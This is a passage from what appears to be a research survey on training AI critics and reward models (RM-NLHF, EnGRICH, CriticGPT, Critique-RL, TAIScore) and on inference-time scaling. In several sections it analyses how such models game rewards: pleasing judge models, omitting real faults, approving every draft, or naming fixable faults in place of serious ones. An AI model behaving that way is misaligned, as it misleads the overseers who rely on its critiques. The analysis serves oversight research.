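| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| SFT on human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| DPO | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| Outcome supervision with GRPO | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 65.9% | 66.6% |
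| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating human critiques was the weakest method, and with Qwen it did worse than no training. The full method beat outcome supervision by about three points with both models. The method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* needs a human critique for every pair, so it was trained on only 12,000 pairs, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to it.

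In a rerun by the developers of a competing method, RM-NLHF did no better than outcome supervision, gaining 0.3 points with Qwen and losing 0.2 with Gemma. The rerun used different base models and a third as many human critiques. Even so, together with the original gain of 1.9 points, it suggests that rewarding overlap with human critiques does little to make verdicts more accurate.

The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of *EnGRICH*. The mismatch columns give the share of correct verdicts that came with a flawed critique. The definition is the same as Wang and colleagues', but the judge is GPT-5.5.

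| Version | Qwen accuracy | Qwen mismatch | Gemma accuracy | Gemma mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.2% | 28.1% | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No reward for critiques | 66.9% | 34.2% | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| No second attempt after eight failures | 68.3% | 30.5% | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| Rubric generator frozen after learning from human critiques | 66.2% | 33.9% | 66.7% | 23.0% |
| No critique supervision on the 48,000 label-only pairs | 67.2% | 32.7% | 67.4% | 22.1% |

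The critique reward reduced the mismatch by about a third with Gemma and a sixth with Qwen, but more than a quarter of Qwen's correct verdicts still came with a critique that the judge considered flawed.

Freezing the rubric generator lowered accuracy the most. With Gemma, the frozen version was slightly worse than plain outcome supervision, and with Qwen it was only 0.3 points better. The rubrics learned from human critiques were therefore not enough to improve verdicts. Most of the gain appeared only after the generator had adjusted its rubrics, and for four-fifths of the pairs it had only preference labels.

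The critiques look much less like the human ones on a stricter measure. GPT-5.5 broke the model's critique and the human's into small claims and measured how much they overlapped, using only pairs on which every model compared had given the right verdict. The full method with Gemma scored 19.4 out of 100, compared with 15.0 without the critique reward. So a critique can agree with the annotator about the main reason but share few of the details.

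The results are more encouraging for policies trained against these reward models. The starting model followed 84.8% of the prompts in a test of precise instructions. Training it against the outcome-supervised reward model lowered the figure to 83.7%, while training it against the *EnGRICH* reward model instead raised the figure to 87.1%. A program can check whether an answer follows these instructions, so this result doesn't depend on grading by another language model.

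### Valid points that the human missed

Both methods treat a human critique as the standard, but human critiques are incomplete. Suppose the pharmacist's critique of the ibuprofen answer mentions only the bleeding risk, and a reward model's critique mentions that risk and two more serious faults that the pharmacist overlooked. RM-NLHF counts the bleeding risk as the only human point, so recall is 1, precision is one third, and F1 is exactly 0.5. The reward model's critique fails, while one that mentions only the bleeding risk would pass. Training would therefore teach the reward model to leave out faults it had correctly found.

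*EnGRICH* avoids this penalty because it scores only the points in its rubric. If the rubric contained only the bleeding risk, both critiques would get full marks, but so would a critique that added two invented faults. RM-NLHF penalizes additional faults and *EnGRICH* ignores them, and neither method can distinguish real ones from invented ones.

A rubric generator could in principle list a fault that no annotator would have noticed, but in these experiments it started from the same base model as the reward model it supervised, so it had no obvious advantage in finding one. Human critiques are most likely to be incomplete or wrong on outputs that people cannot judge unaided, and these rewards would train the model to agree with those critiques.

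Even annotators who can judge the answers may give reasons that other people don't share. Wang and colleagues warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may transfer poorly to regions or cultures with different preferences.

### Language models as the judges of overlap

Language models make almost all the comparisons in this research. GPT-5 mini scores critiques for RM-NLHF during training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the same kind of score to measure the mismatch afterwards. For *EnGRICH*, Qwen3.7-Max writes the reference rubrics and the verifier's training labels, and GPT-5.5 evaluates the results. A reward model that learned to phrase its critiques so that language models readily accept them as a match would do well in both training and evaluation. RM-NLHF's reward model has already over-optimised in this way once, by learning to repeat itself. Evidence that doesn't rely on these comparisons, such as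 passing code tests or following checkable instructions, deserves more weight than a lower mismatch rate.

It is also hard to know how much the human critiques contributed, because Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the one in training, chose and worded the rubric points drawn from them. The researchers varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 and found that more critiques gave better results. But with no human critiques, the rubric generator and verifier also had no training data from Qwen3.7-Max. A fairer comparison would have Qwen3.7-Max write rubrics for the same 12,000 pairs without seeing the human critiques.

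### Sound reasons that did not decide the verdict

A sound critique may also have had no influence on the verdict. RM-NLHF's reward model reasons at length before it writes its critique, and the overlap score covers only the critique. The model could choose an answer because it is longer, then write a critique that names a real fault in the shorter one. If the longer answer were better, the model would earn the full reward. Both methods check whether the verdict and the critique are correct, but not whether the critique led to the verdict. Researchers could test this by replacing the critique with one that makes the opposite point and seeing whether the verdict changes.

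## How are models trained to write useful critiques?

RM-NLHF and *EnGRICH* train reward models that give a critique along with a verdict. A separate critic can help a person judge an answer or help a model revise it. OpenAI trained two early critics of this kind, the first by imitating human critiques and the second by rewarding critiques that people preferred. Most later projects reward a critique for the revision it leads to.

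### Imitating human critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used supervised fine-tuning to train OpenAI language models on critiques by paid labellers. The labellers critiqued summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the story takes place in a video game. The same models also learned to write summaries and to predict whether a summary had a flaw and whether a critique was helpful.

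The researchers then tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. For each summary, one labeller listed every flaw they could find without help, and another did the same after seeing eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. The model wrote some of the summaries and other labellers wrote the rest, deliberately hiding a flaw in some of theirs.

Labellers with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found flaws that other people had deliberately hidden in the summaries 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labellers working alone. The hidden flaws are better evidence than the total count, because a labeller who sees eight critiques may accept invalid ones. The people who hid the flaws judged 71% of the labellers' other points valid with assistance and 73% without, so the extra points were about as sound as the rest. But most of the additional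 flaws were minor, and labellers could already judge these summaries in about ten minutes or less.

The critic had also learned from the same labellers it assisted. It could point out something a colleague would have noticed, but Saunders and colleagues say it was unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written. Rewarding overlap with human critiques, as Wang and colleagues did, has the same limit.

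### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A model may be able to predict that a summary is flawed without being able to name the flaw. Saunders and colleagues measured this by choosing between two summaries in two ways:

- **By detection:** keep the summary that the model rates as less likely to have a flaw.
- **By critique:** have the model critique both summaries, ask a person how serious each valid criticism is, and keep the summary with the less serious flaw.

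Detection picked better summaries than critiques did, so the model has useful information that its critiques leave out. Detection's advantage did not shrink in larger models. Detection also did better on a set of logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

This gap is a problem for oversight because a person who reads only the critiques will miss flaws that the model can detect. But the model may also predict flaws from clues that are not flaws themselves, such as the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor. Training the model to explain such a prediction would not produce a useful critique.

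### Planting bugs to train CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic of computer code built from a GPT-4 model. The human signal came from OpenAI's contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python. Training worked as follows:

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written and inserted a subtle bug.
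2. The contractor described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
3. The contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or raised trivial ones, and how good it was overall.
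4. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings.
5. The critic trained against the reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that needs a separate model to estimate the expected reward.

Contractors who do not know where the bugs are may be unable to tell a real problem from an invented one, and may choose the better-written critique instead. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a known bug. In automated tests, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse than those trained with planted bugs.

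A pharmacist could use the same method by changing "paracetamol" to "ibuprofen" in a sound answer for a patient on warfarin. Any critique that missed the change would get a low rating, however well it was written. But the critic mostly learns about the errors people think of planting. Reinforcement learning taught CriticGPT to leave out of its critiques several kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

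The training still made CriticGPT much better at finding planted bugs. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its original training to do as well.

### Thorough critiques and false alarms

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also raise more trivial or invented problems. McAleese and colleagues addressed this with a search at inference time. The search makes the critic quote a passage of code and comment on it, keeps the critiques that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic add further quotations to those. From the resulting 28 candidates, it chooses the one with the highest value of:

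r + wh

Here r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and w sets how strongly the search favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. With w = 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search picks the shorter critique. With w = 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the longer one. Developers can therefore change the balance between score and length without retraining the critic, but the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data for a policy.

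### CriticGPT and human reviewers

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs and more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. However, the planted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data, and the natural bugs tended to be easier to find because a person had already noticed them.

The human critics took a median of 50 minutes per critique and could run the code, but they made fewer comments than the models and sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library. The researchers describe them as representative of the people who review ChatGPT's answers, and think some other reviewers could beat the models.

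In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft and could edit it. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. These critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly contributed by filtering out bad comments. On natural bugs, raters preferred the assisted critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, no better than the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

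The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Part of the difference may come from using CriticGPT to select which answers to recheck, which is useful but different from helping a reviewer see a fault.

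An early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors choose correct solutions to difficult programming contest problems. They had 20 minutes to choose between a solution that passed all the tests and one that failed, and could not run the code. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique, which they suspect explains the result.

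The CriticGPT results also complicate the earlier finding about detection. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether someone had altered a piece of code, then took the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of those cases. A model trained to detect flaws can therefore miss flaws that a critic finds, so the gap between detection and critique is an unreliable measure of what critiques leave out.

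The researchers did not test whether training on labels from contractors assisted by critics would produce a better policy. Critics could correct some human biases but introduce consistent errors of their own, which a policy trained on those labels could learn to exploit.

### Rewarding the revision

People's ratings are expensive, and critiques are hard to check automatically. It is often easier to check whether a critique leads to a correct revision. The process starts with a prompt x and a draft y. The critic writes a critique c, and another model, the reviser, uses it to write a new version y′. The critic trains to maximise:

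J = E[R(y′)]

R(y′) is 1 if the revision is correct and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over drafts, critiques and revisions. The reviser does not change during training, so the average can rise only if the critiques change.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on 18,820 programming problems without human critiques. The reward came from automatic tests of the revised programs. The critic and the reviser both started from Qwen2.5-Coder. The critic first went through supervised fine-tuning on critiques that the model had written with access to the test results, then reinforcement learning with GRPO, without access to the results. PPO was unstable in this setting because its estimates of critique quality were too noisy.

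The table shows the results on a set of difficult contest problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

| Source of the critique | Correct programs | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 7.9 | – | – |
| Untrained model | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Critic after SFT | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Critic after SFT and GRPO | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the critic's feedback led to more repairs than the untrained model's did, but it also led to more correct programs being broken, so there was no net improvement. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer correct programs.

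### How the revision reward goes wrong

A critic can earn the revision reward by writing the answer for the reviser. It could write, "Replace the answer with: Avoid ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin", and the reviser could copy the sentence. The revision would be correct, but the critique would not explain what was wrong with the draft. A person who could not judge the draft would then have to judge the revision. Xie and colleagues told their critic not to give direct solutions, but the reward does not penalise it for doing so.

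The reward can also favour a critic that approves everything. Suppose 80% of drafts are correct, and the reviser leaves a draft unchanged whenever the critic approves it. A critic that approves every draft gets an average reward of 0.80. Another critic gets half of the wrong drafts fixed, but its false alarms spoil 15% of the correct ones. It gets 0.68 from the drafts that stay correct and 0.10 from the repairs, for a total of 0.78, so training would favour the first critic.

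Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of caution in *Critique-RL*, when they trained critics on school mathematics problems. Critics trained with the revision reward caused fewer correct answers to be changed to wrong ones, but did not get much better at helping to correct wrong answers. Rewarding the improvement, R(y′) − R(y), instead had the same effect. In GRPO the two rewards are equivalent when all the critiques in a group concern the same draft, because subtracting the group's average removes R(y).

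The researchers also tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong draft, 0.2 for keeping a correct one and 0 for any wrong revision. In the example above, a critic that approved everything would now earn 0.16, and the more active critic would earn about 0.24. Critics trained this way corrected more errors, but they also put more correct answers at risk. Under each of the three rewards, critics got better at judging either correct drafts or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

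Finally, a critic may get credit for the reviser's skill or luck. Suppose a reviser corrects a draft half the time, regardless of the critique. Four useless critiques might then be followed by two correct revisions and two wrong ones. GRPO would favour the two critiques followed by correct revisions, and the critic would learn from differences due to chance. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reduces this noise by basing the reward on how often several revisions beat the original. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, rewards feedback only if the revision verifiably improves. This discourages generic advice on answers that need no correction.

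### Judging the draft first

Xi and colleagues' Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. The reward in both stages comes from an answer key, and no human expert or stronger model labels the critiques.

1. The critic says whether a draft is correct and earns 1 if its verdict matches the answer key.
2. The critic earns a reward for a correct revision and a smaller one for a correct verdict. A penalty keeps it close to the critic from the first stage.

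The reward in the second stage is R(y′) + βv, where v is 1 for a correct verdict and β is the weight given to the verdict. A critic that approves a wrong draft now loses part of its reward even if the reviser happens to correct the draft.

The next table gives averages over three sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-7B as both critic and reviser. For "Revision reward only", Xi and colleagues reran Xie and colleagues' method.

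| Critic's training | Correct answers after revision | Correct verdicts on drafts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 61.6% | – |
| SFT | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| Revision reward only, with GRPO | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Critique-RL | 70.6% | 84.6% |

Critique-RL's headline gain of 9.0 points is measured against having no critic. Its gain over the revision reward alone is 3.9 points. On two sets of problems unlike the training data, these gains fall to 5.7 and about 2.5 points, respectively.

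Critique-RL improves the critic's advice as well as its verdicts. When the answer key was used to identify wrong drafts, so that the critic only had to give advice, Critique-RL led to 63.1% correct answers on competition mathematics, compared with 57.6% for the revision reward alone. With a smaller model on the same problems, leaving out the first training stage lowered accuracy by 1.0 point and leaving out the second lowered it by 2.7.

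The researchers had GPT-4o examine 600 critiques that had led to a successful correction. It rated 93% as high quality and found that 96% were right about the draft. About 4% were wrong about the draft but still preceded a correct revision, which suggests that the reviser sometimes succeeds without a sound critique. Because this sample contains only successes, it can't be used to estimate how often the critic misleads the reviser.

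The paper also compares Critique-RL with SuperCorrect, which learns from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, through SFT and then DPO. On school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, SuperCorrect reached 72.8% accuracy and Critique-RL 75.9%. The gap was much larger for verdicts, of which SuperCorrect got 62.2% right and Critique-RL 87.4%. Xi and colleagues think DPO damaged SuperCorrect's judgement because the preference pairs always treated the stronger model's output as better, even when the smaller model's was just as good. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against DPO itself.

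*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) argues more generally for numerical rewards over DPO, because they show how much better one critique is than another, while a preference pair shows only which is better. This extra information is useful only if the numbers are reliable.

*RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both correct verdicts and successful revisions. The paper reports that critics trained with SFT had often reached accurate verdicts through superficial reasoning and given feedback that was hard to act on.

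These methods work best when a program can check the answer. For news summaries, which have no answer key, Xi and colleagues used a reward model instead. The summaries' average score rose from 19.7 without a critic to 20.8 with Critique-RL. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so over-optimisation could explain some of the gain.

### Using revisions to check comparisons of critiques

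Revisions can also help to build a preference dataset of critiques. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, did this without human labels. Their method, MultiCritique, has five steps:

1. Four language models, including GPT-4, list the flaws in an answer.
2. GPT-4 grades every point on each list and combines the sound ones into a single critique. The critic learns to imitate these combined critiques through SFT.
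3. The grades also produce preference pairs, in which one critique has far fewer or less serious errors than the other.
4. Four small models each revise the answer eight times with each critique, giving 32 revisions per critique. A pair stays in the dataset only if the preferred critique leads to better revisions on average. An answer key scores the revisions of mathematics problems, and a reward model scores the others.
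5. A second reward model learns from the remaining 19,700 pairs, and the critic trains against it with PPO.

Averaging over 32 revisions from four models greatly reduces the influence of luck and of any one reviser's habits. Repeating this for every critique during reinforcement learning would take a lot of compute, but the researchers do it only once, when they build the dataset.

The next table shows the 7-billion-parameter critic's results at each stage. GPT-4 rated the critiques and general revisions from 1 to 10. The last column gives the percentage of revisions on mathematics and coding problems that were correct.

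| Training | Critique quality | Quality of general revisions | Correct revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.71 | 5.78 | 19.3% |
| SFT and PPO, without the revision filter | 4.84 | 5.99 | 18.8% |
| SFT and PPO, with the filter | 6.07 | 6.33 | 19.3% |

Without the filter, reinforcement learning made the critiques worse than SFT alone, so GPT-4's grades were not reliable enough to use for the preference pairs. With the filter, GPT-4 rated both critiques and general revisions more highly, but the share of correct revisions in mathematics and coding did not rise. That share is the only measure in the table that doesn't depend on GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 also helped to write and grade the training data, so its ratings may partly reflect how closely the critic had learned to match its preferences. Reinforcement learning did make the critic a better judge of answers, raising the correlation between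 its ratings and people's from 0.58 to 0.63, though the correlation rose almost as much without the filter.

### Critics that train alongside the policy

Creative writing and research reports have no answer key, and a capable reviser may improve them without any critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* by having Qwen3-8B revise its own writing with different kinds of feedback. The drafts averaged 72.3 out of 100.

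| Feedback | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| A critique of this draft from the trained critic | 2.78 |

About a third of the improvement with a matching critique would have happened without any critique, but a critic rewarded only for improvement would get credit for the full improvement.

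The researchers therefore compared three rewards, all supplied by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120B. The first was a rating of the critique alone, and the second was a rating of only whether the revision was better than the draft. For the third, TAIScore, the stronger model read the draft, the critique and the revision. It checked whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed the critique, and whether the revision improved on that weakness, then gave a score from 1 to 10.

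Each critic was trained with GRPO and then critiqued new drafts. When the stronger model preferred a revision to its draft, the two became a preference pair. The policy was trained with DPO on 6,000 of these pairs to make its first drafts as good as its revisions. In the joint version, training alternated between the critic and the policy over three rounds, with the same total amount of data.

| Source of critiques for the policy's training | Writing score | Key points covered in research reports |
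|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 72.3 | 71.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, without critic training | 75.4 | 73.5% |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | 75.2 | 74.2% |
| Critic rewarded for improvement | 75.6 | 74.4% |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 76.0 | 75.2% |
| TAIScore, with joint training | 76.7 | 76.1% |

TAIScore beat both simpler rewards, but by less than a point on the writing test. The reported error ranges are small, but they may understate the uncertainty because they cover repeated outputs from one trained model, not repeated training runs. Most of the improvement came simply from training the policy on revised drafts, since even the critic without special training raised the writing score by about three points.

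Results were clearer in a small human test, in which three university students compared answers to 50 writing prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The majority preferred the jointly trained policy on 36 prompts and the policy from ordinary TAIScore training on five. The students judged only the policies' writing, so the test does not show whether a person could use the critiques to find faults.

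Kim and colleagues also found that a higher-rated critique could be less useful to the reviser. For a martial-arts story, a 32-billion-parameter critic proposed connected changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The stronger model rated this critique 9.0 out of 10 and a smaller critic's simpler suggestions 8.3. But Qwen3-8B scored 8.75 for following the simpler suggestions and only 3.50 for following the more ambitious critique. Across 1,000 prompts, larger critics wrote better-rated critiques but improved the revisions only slightly, while larger revisers improved them much more.

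TAIScore rewards critiques that the current reviser can act on. That makes sense for improving the policy, but it may be the wrong incentive for oversight. If an answer has a serious fault that the reviser cannot repair, a critic can get a higher reward by describing a smaller, fixable one, even though a person deciding whether to trust the answer would need to know about the serious fault.

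## What does more computation at inference time buy?

A critic and a reviser can also improve a model's answers without further training of that model. This is a form of inference-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers. Reasoning models do this by writing a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers mostly train that skill on problems with checkable answers. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted a method for open-ended requests, so they trained a critic and a reviser on HelpSteer3's human critiques and revisions.

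### One pass through the system

The critic and the reviser both started from Llama 3.3 70B. For each prompt, the system works as follows:

1. A general model writes a draft. In most tests this was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, or Nemotron for short.
2. The critic writes ten critiques of the draft.
3. The system discards critiques that call the draft perfectly helpful, then picks up to three of the others at random.
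4. The reviser uses those critiques to write the final answer. This is the version of the reviser that no longer copied drafts unchanged.

The main test was Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from real users, more than half of them about coding. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, and the score is the win rate. Nemotron scored 85.0 alone (95% confidence interval 83.5 to 86.5) and 87.0 with one pass through the system (85.5 to 88.7). The intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence of a gain.

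Weaker models gained far more. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 74.8, and Google's Gemma 2 27B rose from 47.5 to 76.2. Gemma's final score is well above the 62.4 that Llama 3.3 70B scored alone, which suggests the system did more than let a stronger model rewrite a weaker one's answers.

The critic and reviser had to be large. Nemotron's score fell to 83.9 when both were 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

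### Drafts, critiques and revisions

The system can generate more drafts per prompt, more critiques per draft, or more revisions per set of critiques. When this produces several final answers, a reward model picks one. The table gives Arena Hard scores for Nemotron as each quantity grows from 2 to 16, with best-of-N for comparison.

| What increases | 2 | 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, without critiques (best-of-N) | 86.4 | 88.5 |
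| Drafts, each critiqued and revised | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Usable critiques per draft | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Revisions per set of critiques | 88.4 | 89.6 |

Only some of the critic's critiques are "usable", because many describe the answer without suggesting any improvement. The researchers ranked critiques by how often they contained "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" or "but", and had to generate 64 to get 16 usable ones. This crude filter would rank the pharmacist's critique of the ibuprofen answer, which contains none of these words, below a complaint that the answer "lacks detail". NVIDIA (2025) advises users of the released reviser to pass on only the three highest-ranked critiques, because the reviser was trained on no more than three at a time. If users follow this advice, generating more critiques only gives the filter more to choose from.

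With eight drafts and 16 usable critiques of each, the score reached 91.0. Wang and colleagues estimated that this used about 16 times the tokens of a single answer, similar to best-of-16. That estimate matches eight drafts plus eight revisions, but appears to leave out the critiques. If the 64 critiques of each draft were as long as the human ones, together they would contain about 13 times as much text as an average draft, and the system would generate roughly 100 times as much text as a single answer, far more than best-of-16.

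Much of this work can run in parallel, so the researchers estimate that a user would wait only about twice as long as for a single answer.

The researchers then noticed that the reward model sometimes chose badly. Replacing it with a newer one raised the score to 92.7, above OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4) and about level with DeepSeek-R1 (92.3), two leading reasoning models of the time. They made this change after seeing results on the same benchmark, and they did not rerun best-of-16 with the new reward model, so the gap between 92.7 and 88.5 doesn't measure the value of critiques.

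### What critiques added and what selection added

The fairest comparison uses the same 16 drafts with and without revision. Picking the best draft raised Nemotron's score from 85.0 to 88.5, and revising all 16 before picking one raised it to 90.2. Selection alone therefore added 3.5 points, and critiques and revisions together added another 1.7, but the confidence intervals for 88.5 and 90.2 overlap.

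The 1.7 points may not all come from the critiques, either. Revising 16 drafts doubles the number of full answers the system writes, and a reviser might improve some drafts without reading any critique. A comparison with best-of-32, or with 16 drafts revised without critiques, would have helped separate these effects. Selection also mattered most in Chakrabarty and colleagues' test with 20 revisions of each draft.

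Wang and colleagues tested revision without critiques, along with other variants, for a single pass. AlpacaEval uses simple prompts and corrects for answer length, while MT Bench uses medium-difficulty prompts and scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Setup | AlpacaEval | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron's draft alone | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Trained critic and reviser | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 |
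| The same, with a reviser trained only by SFT | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |
| SFT reviser trained and used without critiques | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Trained critic, with Nemotron revising | 66.2 | 8.94 | 85.4 |
| Nemotron critiquing and revising its own draft | 64.6 | 9.11 | 84.6 |

The SFT reviser did better without critiques than with them on the easy prompts of AlpacaEval (67.4 against 64.4), but worse on the hard prompts of Arena Hard (84.5 against 86.4). The researchers conclude that critiques help when a prompt needs specific corrections, such as a code fix, and are unnecessary for simple questions. This is plausible, but the Arena Hard intervals for all six setups overlap, and the AlpacaEval difference is only about twice the standard error of either score.

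Nemotron's critiques of its own drafts did not improve its answers to hard prompts. These critiques were four to five times as long as the trained critic's and often included requests for more detail, so the average answer on MT Bench grew from about 2,200 characters to 3,600. The trained critic may therefore have learned from human critiques to be selective as well as to find faults. Telling Nemotron to think step by step before answering worked even less well than self-critique, scoring 81.2 on Arena Hard.

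### A small human comparison

All of these scores came from language model judges, so in-house annotators also compared Nemotron's single answers with those of the fully scaled system on 50 general prompts, with three annotators per prompt. They judged both answers invalid on six prompts. On the other 44, the scaled system's answer was better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21.

If the whole system and a single draft were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.09). Only three answers were rated more than "slightly better". Because the check compared the whole system with a single draft, it can't separate the effect of critiques from that of selection. It also left out coding, which makes up most of Arena Hard.

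### Distilling the system into one model

Running three models for every request takes a lot of compute. Distillation avoids this by training a single model to imitate the system's answers. Wang and colleagues ran the scaled system on about 22,000 prompts, with Nemotron writing the drafts, and trained three models on the resulting answers using supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Arena Hard before | Arena Hard after |
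|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 88.8 |
| Nemotron | 85.0 | 88.4 |

The two Llama models improved greatly, but they were trained on answers from a system built on Nemotron, which already scored 85.0. Imitating Nemotron's first drafts might have produced much of the same gain. Nemotron's own 3.4-point improvement is better evidence that the system's answers were worth learning from. But its new score is almost the same as the best-of-16 score, so training on the best of 16 unrevised drafts might have worked just as well.

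Longer answers may also have helped. The 8B model's answers to MT Bench more than doubled in length, and Arena Hard, unlike AlpacaEval, does not correct for length. But the model's AlpacaEval score also rose, from 20.9 to 41.5, so length does not explain all of the improvement.

### Voting among critiques

Models can also use inference computation to judge answers. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a generative reward model called DeepSeek-GRM from Gemma 2 27B. It writes principles for judging the answers, then critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Its training used GRPO with an outcome reward of 1 for ranking the best answer first and −1 otherwise.

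Because the model can write different principles and critiques each time, sampling it repeatedly gives different scores. The final score of answer i is the sum over k samples:

S\*_i = S_i,1 + S_i,2 + … + S_i,k

Suppose three samples give the ibuprofen answer 6, 5 and 3, and the paracetamol answer 6, 4 and 8. The first sample is a tie and the second favours the ibuprofen answer, but the paracetamol answer wins 18 to 14 in total. Adding scores gives a serious fault found in one sample more weight than a trivial difference found in another.

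Liu and colleagues also trained a second, "meta" reward model to predict whether a sample has ranked the answers correctly. The system then adds up the scores from only the half of the samples that the meta reward model rates highest. The next table gives average results on four benchmarks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 67.9 |
| One sample, always taking the most likely next token | 69.9 |
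| Sum of 8 samples | 70.6 |
| Sum of 32 samples | 71.0 |
| Best half of 8 samples | 72.0 |
| Best half of 32 samples | 72.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.1 points with 32 samples is over one random sample. The gain is 1.1 points over the second row, which uses no more computation than a random sample. Most of that 1.1-point gain came from the first eight samples.

Using only the sample that the meta reward model rated highest gave 71.5, slightly better than adding up all 32. As in the HelpSteer3 system, choosing well among outputs helped at least as much as producing more of them. But the meta reward model was trained on whether rankings were correct, so it could give a high rating to a poor critique whose ranking was correct by luck.

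Voting helped least where answers were objectively right or wrong. On a benchmark of such answers, accuracy rose from 59.5% with one sample to 60.4% with 32. If each vote had an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of 33 votes would be right about 88% of the time, so the samples must share most of their errors. For example, a reward model that hasn't learned how ibuprofen interacts with warfarin will probably omit the danger from all 32 critiques.

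The meta reward model raised accuracy on this benchmark to 63.2%, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built from the same base reached 66.7% without writing any critiques. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer to compare against, it reached 91.6%, so its errors came mainly from not having the right answer.

Different models share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a 2026 paper on panels of language-model judges, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

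n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate judges in the study, frontier models from several companies, had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent judges. Panels that mixed frontier and open-weight models did better.

### Models that already reason at length

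A model that reasons at length may correct many of its own errors before it answers, leaving fewer for a critic to find. NVIDIA reports that the HelpSteer3 system raised the Arena Hard score of a newer reasoning model, *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1*, from 88.3 to 93.4. But the model card lists 88.3 as the score with reasoning switched off, so the gain does not show that critiques help a model that already reasons at length.

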